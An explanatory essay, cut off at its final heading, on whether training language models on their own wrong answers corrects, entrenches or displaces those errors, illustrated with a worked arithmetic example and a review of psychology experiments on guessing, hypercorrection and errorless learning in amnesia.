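# Can exposure to one's own errors during training entrench them rather than correct them?

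## How a model meets its own errors in training

Language models, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, learn partly from their own mistakes, as people do. A teacher corrects a pupil's wrong sum, and developers use a model's wrong answer in further training. Both learners go through the error again, and repetition is also how habits form. Exposure to an error might therefore remove it, strengthen it or replace it with a different one. The practical problem is to find out which conditions lead to each result.

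In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Ferster introduced errorless learning, in which lessons are designed so that the learner gives few or no wrong answers. B. F. Skinner, who helped develop the technique, held that learning does not need errors and blamed them on badly designed lessons. The rival approach, errorful learning, lets people guess wrong and then corrects them. Developers of language models face a similar choice. They can try to keep wrong answers out of the training material, or they can include them and try to mark them as wrong, which can be done in several quite different ways.

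### How training moves an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from all the text before that token. Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?" and assigns 0.60 to the answer 398, 0.20 to the correct answer, 408, and the remaining 0.20 to other numbers. (These figures, and all later ones for this example, are invented for illustration.) Over many tries, the model will answer 398 about six times in ten. The error could come from computing 17 × 4 as 58 instead of 68, then adding it to 17 × 20, or 340, to get 398.

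Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers from which it computes its output. Developers choose a loss, a formula that scores the model's output, with lower scores being better. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text to be learned, called the target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives this loss for both initial training and later instruction. In the example, the loss is 1.61 if the target is 408 but only 0.51 if it is 398, because the model already favours 398. An algorithm then calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

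The probabilities of all possible answers to a question add up to one, so a training step that raises the probability of one answer must lower the probability of others. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so a step taken on one question also slightly shifts the answers to other questions, including the same question in different words.

After the initial training on huge amounts of text, developers turn the raw model into something useful through post-training. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting what data a model was trained on, lists three methods that current post-training typically involves, each of which treats an output differently.

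Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy a target output. Training raises the probability of the target token by token, and the basic form of the method has no way to mark an output as bad. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred over the other, with a loss that falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the score sets the size and direction of the update. Lambert explains that a positive score makes the answer's tokens more likely and a negative score makes them less likely. Group-based versions compare each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts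 at the same question.

An update that lowers the probability of a given output is called a negative gradient. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning both use such updates.

### Whose error it is

Much of the wrong text in a model's training set comes from sources other than the model itself. Researchers distinguish these sources with two terms borrowed from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule a learner uses to choose what to do. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines on-policy learning as updating a model on outputs sampled from its current version, with feedback computed on those outputs. Off-policy learning uses outputs from any other source, including human demonstrations, another model's solutions, fixed sets of preference pairs, and outputs from earlier versions of the same model.

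*On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares on-policy reinforcement learning and off-policy learning from a stronger model to two ways of learning chess. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, where the player gets feedback on their own play but only once per game. Off-policy learning is like watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

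Whether training data are on-policy or off-policy determines which of a model's mistakes the training addresses. If another model produced a data set of wrong answers to 17 × 24, most of them 428, training against those answers may do little for a model that usually answers 398. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that off-policy supervision can fail to directly correct errors that arise only in text the learner itself produces. But off-policy data can also show a model good answers that it would hardly ever reach by itself.

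Lambert notes that "on-policy" in work on preferences often includes answers sampled from the model just before preference training began. Under the strict definition, those answers become off-policy once the first updates have changed the model. The strict definition is safer here, because training can keep using a stored 398 long after the model has stopped producing it.

### Five ways for 398 to enter training

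The simplest way a model meets its own errors in training is by copying them. The fine-tuning data lists 398, a wrong answer, as the solution to the question, perhaps because nobody checked a batch of model-written solutions. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of 398 just as it would for a correct answer, because the loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true.

A developer who knows that the answer is wrong might keep it and attach a warning, for instance "The following answer is incorrect: 398." If the loss covers the whole text, the update still raises the probability of 398, but it does so in the context of the warning. The developer hopes that the model will learn to connect the number with the warning and that its ordinary answers will not change. Because the parameters are shared, the increase may spread to other contexts, and whether it does is an empirical question.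 The position of the warning also matters in principle. A model predicts each token from the text before it, so a warning that comes after 398 plays no part in predicting that number.

A more direct approach is to lower the probability of the wrong answer. The 398 can be the rejected answer in a preference pair, with 408 as the preferred one, or it can be a failed attempt in reinforcement learning. Both methods can lower its probability through negative gradients, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists as occurring in DPO (a method that trains on preference pairs), group-based reinforcement learning and machine unlearning (the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model). The preference pair also gives corrective feedback by supplying the right answer, while a failed attempt taken alone is only marked wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning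 in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, point out that an objective which only lowers the likelihood of selected outputs specifies no target to learn. Lowering the probability of 398 raises the probability of other outputs, but such an objective doesn't specify which ones.

Feedback can also be coarse because many reinforcement learning algorithms, as Lambert describes, give every token in an attempt the same score. Suppose a failed attempt reads "17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398". Only the second multiplication is wrong, but training also discourages the first multiplication and the final addition. Thinking Machines gives a similar example, in which a model wrongly answers 21 to an arithmetic question and training moves it away from that attempt without locating the mistake.

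Developers can also show a model an error without training it to produce that error. Loss masking excludes chosen tokens from the loss but keeps them in the text as context. Developers routinely mask users' questions, because they want the model to learn to answer questions, not write them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, applied loss masking to mistakes. In a worked multiplication, they replaced a correct addition, 9872 + 86380 = 96252, with one that had a carrying error and gave 106252. After it they added the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct addition. The loss covered the admission and the correction but not the wrong line, which stayed in the context.

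In the running example, 398 would be masked from the loss, and the model would be trained on the correction that follows, "That is wrong; the answer is 408." The update makes the model more likely to produce the correction once 398 is in the context. It doesn't directly change the probability of writing 398 in the first place, though it may do so indirectly through shared parameters.

A small change in the training settings can turn this arrangement back into plain copying. Suppose the assistant answers 398, the user asks it to check, and the assistant then answers 408. Lambert describes two common ways of masking such conversations. A developer can train only on the assistant's final turn, so that the 398 is just context, or on every assistant turn, so that the 398 is a target along with the 408. A reader can't tell from the transcript which method the developer used.

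Finally, training may treat 398 as correct because the model gave that answer most often or judged it correct. A developer without an answer key might sample many answers to the question and treat the most frequent one as correct. An answer that comes from the model in either way and is then used as correct in training is called a pseudo-label. In the example, the vote will tend to settle on 398 because it is the most probable answer, and counting more samples makes that outcome more likely. The label also discards the model's uncertainty, because it marks 398 as correct without recording that the model's preference for it was 0.60.

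Judgment can have the same effect. In the usual procedure, preference data may come from human or AI raters (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024, *Unintentional Unalignment*). If the model rates its own answers and its judgment shares the habit, it may prefer 398 to 408, and training meant to make errors less likely will make the right answer less likely instead. Self-alignment, in which a model criticises, revises or scores its own outputs and then learns from the result, accepts this risk in order to need fewer human labels.

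### Three outcomes, and why the loss does not separate them

To find out what the training did, one has to give the trained model the original question again, without the warning or the visible mistake, and look at the probabilities of its answers. Correction means that 408 has become more likely where 398 used to occur. Entrenchment means that 398 is at least as likely as before, or that it returns after a delay. Displacement means that 398 has become less likely but another wrong answer, such as 418, has become more likely.

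In preference training, a falling loss can be weak evidence that the model is improving, even though it looks encouraging in all three cases. The following figures illustrate this with two runs that start from the same model and train it to prefer 408 to 398.

| Answer | Before training | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 398 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
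| 418 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| All others | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Run A is a correction, and run B is a displacement in which the model now usually answers 418. The DPO loss is the same in both because it depends on how much the ratio of 408's probability to 398's has grown since the start, and in both runs that ratio rose from one third to three. Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the probability of preferred answers while the preference loss improves. They give the same reason for it, that lowering the loss requires only a wider gap between the two answers.

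Likelihood displacement is a narrower term than displacement because it requires the preferred answer to lose probability, as 408 does in run B. If 408 had stayed at exactly 0.20 while 418 took over, the error would still have been displaced, but there would have been no likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when the probability moves to an equally correct response, such as from "408" to "The answer is 408".

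The categories can overlap. If a run ended with 398 at 0.62 and 408 at 0.36, the preference loss would be lower than at the start, and both answers would have gained probability at the expense of the rest. By the definitions, the model would be partly corrected and its error would also be entrenched, so one has to report both probabilities.

The loss can be misleading in other kinds of training too. When 398 is the target, whether through careless copying or a pseudo-label, the loss falls because the error is becoming more likely. With a masked error, the loss measures how well the model repairs a 398 that is already there, not how often it will write one unprompted. In reinforcement learning, the loss has even less meaning. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy optimization chapter of an online course on the subject, states that "The loss function means nothing." It explains that developers build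 this loss so that its gradient points the right way for the current model on freshly sampled data. After the first step, the loss no longer tracks performance, and it can keep falling on that batch while the answers get worse.

Delayed effects are a problem for all of them. The loss measures the model only during the run, on the examples in that run. If 398 comes back after later training on another subject, the earlier loss curve will not have shown it.

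### What experiments on people can contribute

Human experiments are relevant because psychologists can directly vary exposure to an error. They can have some people guess and others read the answer, supply or withhold the right answer, ask how sure people were, and test them again days later. Each of these has some counterpart in model training, so the experiments suggest conditions worth testing in models.

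Memory is a weak point in the comparison. A person who said 398 and heard "No, 408" may remember the wrong guess, the correction and their order. When the question returns, 398 may come to mind first, along with the knowledge that it was wrong. Some psychologists think this recollection is part of how people learn from corrected errors. *You won’t guess that*, a study of guessing in foreign-language learning, discusses the idea that an error can help a learner reach the right answer if the learner recalls the error at the test.

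By default, a weight update changes the model's parameters slightly but leaves no separate record that the model produced 398 and that somebody rejected it. Developers who want the model to have that information must write it into the text, as they try to do with attached warnings and masked mistakes. People with severe amnesia are in some respects closer to the model's position, since a wrong answer can leave a trace in them without any memory that it was wrong. Human results that depend on remembering the error therefore need further argument before we can conclude much from them about weight updates. Results from learners who lack that memory carry over somewhat more easily, although a brain and a gradient step are very different.

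## Experiments in which people guess wrong and are then corrected

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists expected that giving a wrong answer would strengthen it. Skinner thought a mistake would become entrenched and the teacher would have to backtrack to erase it, as the psychologist Janet Metcalfe explains in The Hechinger Report's *Getting errors all wrong*. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) also count Albert Bandura among the early theorists who held this view. The educational psychologist David Ausubel warned in 1968 that pupils who make errors are practising wrong methods, which are hard to replace later.

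Interference theory gave one reason to worry that errors become entrenched. As Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia (2021) summarise it in *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning*, making an error makes the wrong answer more distinctive, so that it competes with the right one when the person tries to remember. Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012), in *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, cite a 1965 finding by Butler and Peterson that tests can "stamp in" errors, so that people give the same wrong answer on later tests. But repeating an error is only weak evidence that making it the first time did harm. Someone who believes that 17 × 24 is 398 will probably write 398 on two tests either way. To measure the harm, an experimenter has to have some learners make an error and others not, and then give everyone the right answer.

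### Guessing before seeing the answer

In *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) used material that people could hardly ever guess correctly. In four of their six experiments, participants learned pairs of loosely related words, such as "frog–pond". Few people who see "frog" think of "pond" first, so participants who had to guess the second word nearly always gave a wrong one, such as "toad". The psychologists excluded the rare correct guesses from the analysis, so every item they analyzed from the guessing condition was one the participant had guessed wrong.

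In one of these experiments, described in Scientific American's *The Pluses of Getting It Wrong*, students in the guessing condition had eight seconds to guess and then five seconds to study the complete pair. In the reading condition, they studied the complete pair for all thirteen seconds. Although the guessers saw the right answer for less than half as long and had just produced a competing answer, they remembered the pairs about 10% better, both immediately after the session and after an average delay of 38 hours.

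The other two experiments used invented trivia questions, such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?" There was no such war, so nobody could know the "correct" answer, the Harris Treaty. The psychologists mixed these questions with genuine ones to make people try. Hays and colleagues recount that guessers remembered more of the invented answers than readers who saw the answer for the same length of time. But the guessers had also spent extra time on the question, which could explain the difference. When the readers got more than twice as long with the answer, recall was equal in the two conditions. So the trivia experiments show that a wrong guess did no net harm, and the word-pair experiments, in which total time was equal, are stronger evidence that guessing helped.

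Kornell and colleagues suggested that trying to guess activates ideas related to the cue. Someone guessing which word is paired with "frog" may have ponds, jumping and the colour green in mind when the answer, "pond", appears, and can link it to those ideas. If so, the answer has to appear before that activation fades for the guess to help.

Hays and colleagues tested this by varying the delay between the guess and the answer. Seventy students learned 60 word pairs. For half of the pairs they guessed and then saw the answer, and for the other half they saw the complete pair twice. The two steps came either one after the other or about nine and a half minutes apart. Guessing led to better recall than a second look at the pair when the answer came immediately, but worse recall when it came late. In a follow-up with 45 students, a wrong guess with a late answer led to about the same recall as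 a single five-second look at the pair without a guess. The delay therefore cancelled the benefit of guessing, but the wrong guess did not reduce recall.

But the students also repeated some of their own wrong guesses. In the follow-up experiment, they had first guessed the cue's most common associate on about 17% of trials. On the final test, they gave their own earlier wrong guess at a rate of 40%, compared with only 9% for the most common associate. Hays and colleagues call the earlier guess "a powerful lure". The procedure improved recall on average, but it also produced errors that might not have occurred without it.

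A third experiment reversed the final test, giving people "pond" and asking for "frog", so that "toad" no longer competed with "pond" as the response. On this test, guessing did help when the answer came late. This suggests that interference from the guess had hidden some of the learning in the delayed condition.

How much delayed feedback hurts learning also depends on the material. Mera and colleagues report that Kornell found a benefit from late feedback in 2014 with trivia questions, but not with word pairs. They suspect that richer material activates a wider network. This matters for teaching because feedback in schools often comes late, as *The Pretesting Effect* points out. The order of testing and studying may matter too. *Sorry, Am I Intruding?* compares tests taken before studying a text with tests taken afterwards. In its first experiment, both led to similar final recall, but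 wrong information intruded more often when the test came after studying. One plausible reason is that learners who err after studying may be left with the wrong answer as their most recent one, since they don't go on to read the text that would correct it.

### Which guesses help

A wrong guess seems to need some connection with the answer to help learning. Huelser and Metcalfe (2012), in *Making related errors facilitates learning, but learners do not know it*, gave some participants related word pairs and others unrelated ones. People either studied a pair for five or ten seconds, or spent five seconds producing a wrong guess before the answer appeared. Mera and colleagues report that guessing helped only with related pairs, where the wrong guess also tended to be close in meaning to the right answer. With an unrelated pair such as "pillow–leaf", thinking of words that go with "pillow"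 gives the learner nothing to connect with "leaf".

Most participants believed that studying without errors had worked better, even though they had just done better after guessing. *Testing before learning* reports the same misjudgment more recently. Learners' own judgments are therefore poor evidence on this question, because a method that feels easy can teach them less.

Closeness in meaning also seems to matter more than closeness in form. In experiments by Cyr and Anderson (2015), wrong guesses helped memory when people guessed a word from its category but hurt it when they guessed from its first letters. Cyr and Anderson (2018) later attributed the benefit to actively producing conceptual errors, which they compare with other ways of making people think about what a word means. That would explain why "toad" helps with "pond" and why a word that merely looks or sounds like the answer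 might only interfere.

Metcalfe and Huelser, in *Learning from errors is attributable to episodic recollection rather than semantic mediation*, argue that a wrong guess helps because people later recall making it, rather than because it links the cue to the answer, as when "frog" leads to "toad" and "toad" leads to "pond". They used ambiguous words such as "palm", and in some cases made the error relate to the tree sense while the answer, "hand", related to the other. According to Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from errors?*, even these misleading errors helped, provided that people later remembered both the error and the answer. People with amnesia do not seem to get the same benefit, which also fits the idea that recalling the error itself helps the learner.

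The largest doubt is whether people learn to link the answer to the question or only to recognize the answer. In 2014 Potts and Shanks found that guessing helped even when people could have had no idea of the answer, as with very rare English words. But the final test was multiple-choice and the wrong options were new, so a participant could pick the right definition because it looked familiar, without knowing which word it defined.

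Seabrooke, Hollins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from failure*, tried to distinguish familiarity with the words from knowledge of the connection between them. Participants learned definitions such as "gadoid = fish" and "spoffish = fussy". In the study condition, they looked at each pair for 17 seconds. In the guessing condition, they had ten seconds to guess the definition and then saw the answer for seven. Afterwards, half of the 96 students in the first experiment had to say whether they had seen individual words before, and the other half had to produce the definitions.

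Guessing improved recognition of the definitions by nearly 12 percentage points. It did not improve recall, on which guessers scored 1.7 points lower than those who had studied, a difference well within chance. Overall recall was only about 13%, so a real gain could have gone unnoticed. A second experiment with 48 students used an easier recall test, and the average score rose to 33%. Guessing still gave no advantage, with scores 5.7 points lower than for studying. The statistical analysis supported the absence of a benefit, rather than merely failing to find one.

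In the third experiment, people saw pairs of words and had to say whether the two had appeared together. As before, guessing helped them to recognise single definitions but not the right pairing. In a final experiment with Basque nouns, guessing improved recognition but made people worse at producing the answer.

These results limit what a teacher can claim for errorful learning. Correcting an error means becoming better able to recall the right answer from the question. Kornell and colleagues found that guessing had this effect for word pairs related in meaning. For unrelated pairs, guessing only made the right answer more familiar.

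Later research on language apps suggests that guessing may help people learn vocabulary as well. *Duolingo-inspired pretesting with words and pictures improves vocabulary learning* compares multiple-choice guessing with reading in four experiments on Spanish words, using pictures instead of English translations. Pictures may give learners more to connect with a foreign word than a definition does.

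### From guesses to real mistakes

In most of these experiments, a guess is wrong only because the experimenter chose a different answer, an artificial feature that Maraver and colleagues criticise. For example, "toad" is a good partner for "frog", but it is marked wrong if the experimenter chose another word. The participant also had no prior commitment to the guess. The experiments can therefore show that producing an error is often harmless, but they provide less evidence about removing an error that a person already holds.

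Maraver and colleagues studied errors that people make sincerely. They had 120 students in Lisbon read sentences such as "The baby stayed awake all night", which people often remember as "The baby cried all night" because they infer that the baby was crying. Some students then filled the gap in "The baby ____ all night", while others read completed sentences, half of which contained the false version. Half of the students in each group saw the original sentence as feedback.

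Feedback reduced false memories more in students who had just tried to recall the sentence than in those who had only reread it. This comparison was flawed because the readers all saw a fixed share of false sentences, while the students who recalled made varying numbers of errors. In a second experiment, the psychologists therefore showed the readers exactly the responses that a student in the recall group had given. The recall group still gained more from correction. Learners' own errors therefore seem more useful to them than errors supplied by other people.

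Recalling a memory may make it easier to change for a short time, which is the explanation Maraver and colleagues favour. They also expected recall without feedback to strengthen the false memory. The two ideas are compatible, since a learner who recalls an error and isn't corrected has rehearsed it once more.

### A verdict is rarely enough

Feedback needs to give people the right answer. In a 2005 study, Pashler and colleagues taught people pairs of Luganda and English words and varied the feedback after each answer. When people received the correct answer after an error, their retention a week later was almost six times as high as without it. Being told only that their answer was wrong did not help. Mera and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the wider literature, and add that people seldom correct errors spontaneously.

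In a vocabulary test, a person who thinks that a Luganda word means "river" and hears "wrong" still has thousands of English words to choose from. A model that fails an attempt in reinforcement learning has much the same problem, although it may get many more attempts at the question than a person does.

Telling learners that an answer is wrong can be enough to correct it if they also know the right answer. In 2011 Metcalfe and Finn told people that their answers to general-knowledge questions were wrong and asked them to try again. Some then gave the right answer, and they did so more often when they had been confident in the wrong one. This seems odd, because confidence should make an error harder to give up.

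### Why confident errors are easier to correct

Butterfield and Metcalfe reported in 2001 that people learn a correction more easily when they were confident in their wrong answer than when they were guessing. They called this the hypercorrection effect. For example, someone who is quite sure that the music associated with the Cajuns of Louisiana is jazz would tend to learn the correct answer, zydeco, more easily than someone who said "jazz" as a wild guess. This is the opposite of what one would expect if confidence reflects how strong an answer is in memory.

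The finding has held up well. *Memory and truth* (Metcalfe and Eich, 2019) lists experiments that found it in children and young adults, with general-knowledge questions and classroom material, and on immediate and delayed tests. *Hypercorrection of high confidence errors in the classroom* reports the same pattern among college students in an introductory horticulture course.

One explanation is that a person who was sure of "jazz" is surprised to see "zydeco" and so pays more attention to it. If that is right, people should also remember incidental details of the surprising feedback. Fazio and Marsh found in 2009 that people were better at remembering the colour of a correction's letters when the correction followed a confident error.

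*Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (Fazio, 2010) found that people were also better at remembering the source of the feedback when they had been unsure of an answer that turned out to be right. There was no error to correct in that case, so the improvement is more likely to come from the mismatch between what people expected and what they heard. Brain recordings in *On Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* support this explanation, and the paper attributes the hypercorrection effect in both young and older adults to attention.

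The other explanation is prior knowledge. Confidence is not randomly assigned in these experiments, and people tend to be more confident about subjects they know something about, so the person who confidently says "jazz" may already have heard of zydeco. Learning the answer then means favoring a word already in memory rather than storing a new one. The second guesses in Metcalfe and Finn's experiment support this. In the horticulture course, too, students who knew more about the subject tended to be more confident in their errors and to correct them more effectively.

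Both explanations are probably partly right. Surprise alone would not let anyone produce "zydeco" before hearing it, and knowledge of Louisiana music doesn't obviously help a person remember the colour of the letters. *On Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks* also found that older adults corrected their confident errors about as well as young adults and were better at correcting their unsure ones. That fits with older adults knowing more to begin with, though the paper's own explanation stresses attention.

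The hypercorrection effect compares errors across questions, and learners tend to make confident errors on questions where they are already closer to the truth. Because of this prior knowledge, the effect doesn't show that a firmly held error is easy to correct in someone who has never met the right answer. Fazio ruled out one version of this problem with an analysis showing that "tricky" questions did not cause the effect.

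Teachers can try to produce the surprise on purpose with a refutation text, which identifies a common misconception as wrong before explaining the facts. An ordinary text gives only the facts. In 2015 van Loon and colleagues had school pupils answer science questions, rate their confidence, and read one kind of text or the other. The refutation texts were better at correcting misconceptions that pupils had held confidently, but not those held with little confidence. A refutation text puts the misconception beside the right explanation, so pupils can notice a contradiction they might otherwise miss.

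Discussing errors in class can have a similar effect. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) report that students learned more when teachers discussed with them their errors and the reasons for them than when the discussion concentrated on the corrections. Here too, hearing about the error seems useful to people who can connect it with the right answer and the reason they went wrong.

### Corrections that wear off

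Most studies in this literature retest people minutes after the feedback. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested whether the correction lasts in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*. Their participants answered general-knowledge questions about science, rated their confidence and saw the correct answers. Half answered the questions again immediately, and the other half answered them again a week later.

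After a week, people were still better at correcting their confident errors than their unsure ones, but they corrected fewer of both than people who took the test immediately. When they failed to correct an error, they were more likely to repeat the same wrong answer if they had originally been sure of it. For example, a person who was sure of "jazz" is more likely than one who guessed it to answer "zydeco" a week later, but also more likely to repeat "jazz" if they have forgotten "zydeco".

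This apparent contradiction makes more sense if the correction added the right answer without erasing the old one, which could then return as the newer memory faded. An unsure guess is held less strongly in memory, so people who forget its correction are more likely to give no answer or make a different mistake. By the definitions used here, confident errors are therefore more susceptible to both correction and delayed entrenchment, but an immediate test will show only the correction.

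Fazio's thesis reports that confident errors which people had corrected after feedback were still corrected a week later. So only some errors return, and this doesn't undo the general advantage. But those are the errors teachers most want to remove, since a confident misconception is more likely than a guess to influence what a person says or does.

In a 2012 interview with Duke Today, Butler drew on other memory research to suggest that students practise retrieving the right answer so that they might avoid slipping back. Metcalfe and Miele then tested the idea in 2014 and found that a test between the feedback and the final test blocked the return of confident errors. Seeing "zydeco" once makes it available for a while, but having to produce it gives students practice recalling it in response to the question they used to answer with "jazz".

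The intervening test result fits the other findings on practice in these experiments. Producing a wrong guess also makes it easier to recall, as the returning guesses in Hays and colleagues' experiment showed. People had a good chance of remembering the right answer if they got it promptly and then produced it themselves, but the wrong guess was more likely to return if the correction came late or if they saw the right answer once and never used it.

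### When the correction is false

All of this assumes that the feedback is true. Metcalfe and Eich tested what happens when it is false. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and then saw a word in red that they had to remember, which was either the true answer or a plausible false one. Later they had to recall the red word and then give the answer they believed was factually correct.

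The fullest version of the experiment had 40 students and 128 questions, and did not tell the students which red words were true.

| First answer | Red word | Recalled the red word | Gave the true answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | 53% | 42% |
| Wrong | False | 54% | 3% |
| Right | False | 71% | 87% |
| Right | True | 96% | 95% |

People who had made an error remembered false corrections as well as true ones. They also showed hypercorrection for both, meaning they were more likely to remember a correction after a confident error, even when the correction was false. Surprise can explain this easily, because a false correction contradicts the learner as sharply as a true one. Prior knowledge explains it less easily, because nobody can have known all along that a false answer was right.

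People who had first answered correctly were much harder to mislead. They could remember the false word when asked for it, but most went back to the correct answer at the end. The more confident they had been, the less likely they were to remember the false word. Their final accuracy was still lower after false feedback (87%) than after true feedback (95%). In an earlier experiment with 29 students, accuracy on questions they had originally got right fell to 60% after false feedback.

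The 3% in the table shows that these people had little protection against the false word. Learners check feedback against what they know, and someone who has just made an error on a question often lacks the knowledge to do that. The score doesn't show how much the false word added to their ignorance, because they had been wrong before they saw it and the experiment had no group that erred and received no feedback.

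Students were also less likely to use true corrections when they had reason to distrust them. In the experiment with 29 students, true feedback always followed errors and false feedback always followed right answers, but the students did not know this. When they had to recall the red word, they remembered corrections to their confident errors better than corrections to their unsure ones. That advantage had disappeared by the final test, in which they gave the true answer to only 48% of the questions they had first got wrong. Metcalfe and Eich then repeated the experiment with another 29 students and told them each time whether the red word was true. The advantage for confident errors now lasted to the final test, and the students correctly answered 66% of the questions they had first got wrong.

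## Studies in which people repeat their errors

Volunteers in guessing experiments can usually remember what they guessed and that it was wrong. Psychologists have also studied people who cannot remember this, mostly after a brain injury, and healthy people who get stuck on the same word again days after seeing the answer. Studies of these two groups provide the most direct human evidence that making an error can strengthen it.

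### Guessing without a memory of the guess

Psychologists call the conscious recollection of a past event explicit memory. Implicit memory is the influence of past experience on someone who does not recollect it. In priming, for example, people who have recently heard "artist" are more likely to think of it when they need a word beginning with "ar", even if they have forgotten hearing it.

Amnesia badly damages explicit memory but leaves much of implicit memory working. In *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015) describe an experiment in which people with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words. Some of them had Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that usually results from alcoholism. The participants had trouble recognising the words they had practised, but they still had the skill 13 weeks later. Implicit learning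 can therefore last a long time, so an error learned this way may also persist.

Baddeley and Wilson (1994), in *When implicit learning fails*, proposed that one of the main functions of explicit memory is to eliminate errors. Saying a word primes it, whether it is right or wrong. Healthy learners can often reject a wrong guess that comes to mind again because they remember that it was wrong, but people with amnesia lack this safeguard.

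To test this, Baddeley and Wilson studied people with amnesia, healthy older adults and healthy young adults. They gave them the opening letters of words, choosing letters that could begin many words. In the errorful condition they encouraged people to guess, and in the errorless condition they supplied the right word at once. They then tested what people had learned over nine trials. All three groups learned better without guessing, but the advantage was largest for those with amnesia, all 16 of whom benefited. The wrong words people gave on the tests also fitted the hypothesis.

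Wrong guesses helped healthy people in the "frog–pond" experiments but held them back in Baddeley and Wilson's task. The material probably explains much of the difference, because the guesses in this task shared letters with the answer rather than meaning, as did the guesses that hurt memory in Cyr and Anderson's experiments. The task was therefore a hard test of errorful learning for anybody, and the comparison between groups is more informative than the overall advantage of avoiding errors.

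### Which kind of memory the errors harm

Most people with amnesia have some explicit memory left. In 1998 Hunkin, Squires and colleagues argued instead that errorless learning works by helping this remaining memory, and that implicit memory plays no part in the benefit.

Their main experiment also used opening letters. A participant who saw "ar" might guess "arches" and "arrows" before arriving at "artist", or might hear "artist" immediately. Participants then took two tests. In the first, meant to measure implicit memory, they completed a fragment such as "– – T – S –" with any word that fitted. In the second, they saw "ar" again and tried to recall the word they had learned. Errorless learning helped on the second test but not on the first, and scores on the two tests did not correlate.

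Page, Wilson and colleagues, in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, point out a serious flaw in the first test. Neither "arches" nor "arrows" fits the fragment, so a participant's earlier errors could not compete with "artist", however strongly guessing had primed them. The test could therefore measure implicit memory for the right word but not detect harm from the wrong ones.

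Page and colleagues also question whether explicit memory could explain the disadvantage. If people remember the learning session well enough to know which words were wrong, they can reject them, and errors should do little damage. Explicit memory could cause the disadvantage only if it were good enough for people to recall their wrong guesses but too vague for them to know that the guesses were wrong. They argue that such a memory is hard to distinguish from an implicit one.

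In their first experiment, Page and colleagues tested 23 people with lasting memory impairments, severe in nine of them. In the errorful condition, participants had three guesses at each five-letter word before hearing the answer and writing it down. They went through the list of 12 words three times. In the errorless condition, they heard each word immediately and wrote it down, also three times. The researchers then gave them the opening letters and asked for either the first word that came to mind or the word they had written down.

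When asked for the first word that came to mind, severely impaired people gave an average of 2.2 of the six right answers after errorless learning and 0.8 after guessing. The moderately impaired group averaged 2.9 and 1.1. Healthy people who had never seen the words would get about 0.5 right by chance, judging from their scores on a similar list, so three rounds of correction had barely improved the severely impaired group's chances of giving the right answer after guessing. Results were similar when the question referred to the words people had written down.

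These scores show that correction failed, but people may simply have forgotten the answers. A second experiment, with 20 people, provided more direct evidence that the errors had persisted. After the errorful session, participants picked out from a list the words they had written down earlier. The list included six of each person's own wrong guesses, which they had never written down.

| Share of words accepted as ones they had written down | Severe impairment | Moderate impairment |
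|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78% | 89% |
| Their own wrong guesses | 50% | 76% |
| New words | 9% | 11% |

Both groups easily rejected new words but often accepted their own mistakes as words they had been taught. In a separate task, participants rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easy they were to picture, and were later asked which kind of rating they had given each word. The severely impaired group got 46 out of 77 right, not reliably better than guessing. Healthy people close in age to the moderately impaired group got 112 out of 123.

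The severely impaired group benefited from errorless learning despite having almost no memory of where they had met a word, so Page and colleagues conclude that implicit memory is enough to produce the advantage. That seems right, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from explicit memory in milder cases. One result from the second experiment suggests that explicit memory can protect people from the effects of their wrong guesses. When asked for the word they had written down, the moderately impaired group scored 1.8 after guessing and 2.1 after errorless learning, a difference well within chance. Baddeley and Wilson's hypothesis would predict this for people who can recall a little of what happened. But the same group showed a large errorless advantage on the same question in the first experiment, so the result may be a fluke.

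The procedure also exposed people to many more errors than most classroom teaching would. A participant could make up to nine wrong guesses for each word but wrote down the correct word only three times. The experiments therefore don't show how much harm a single corrected error does to someone with amnesia.

### Errorless learning in treatment

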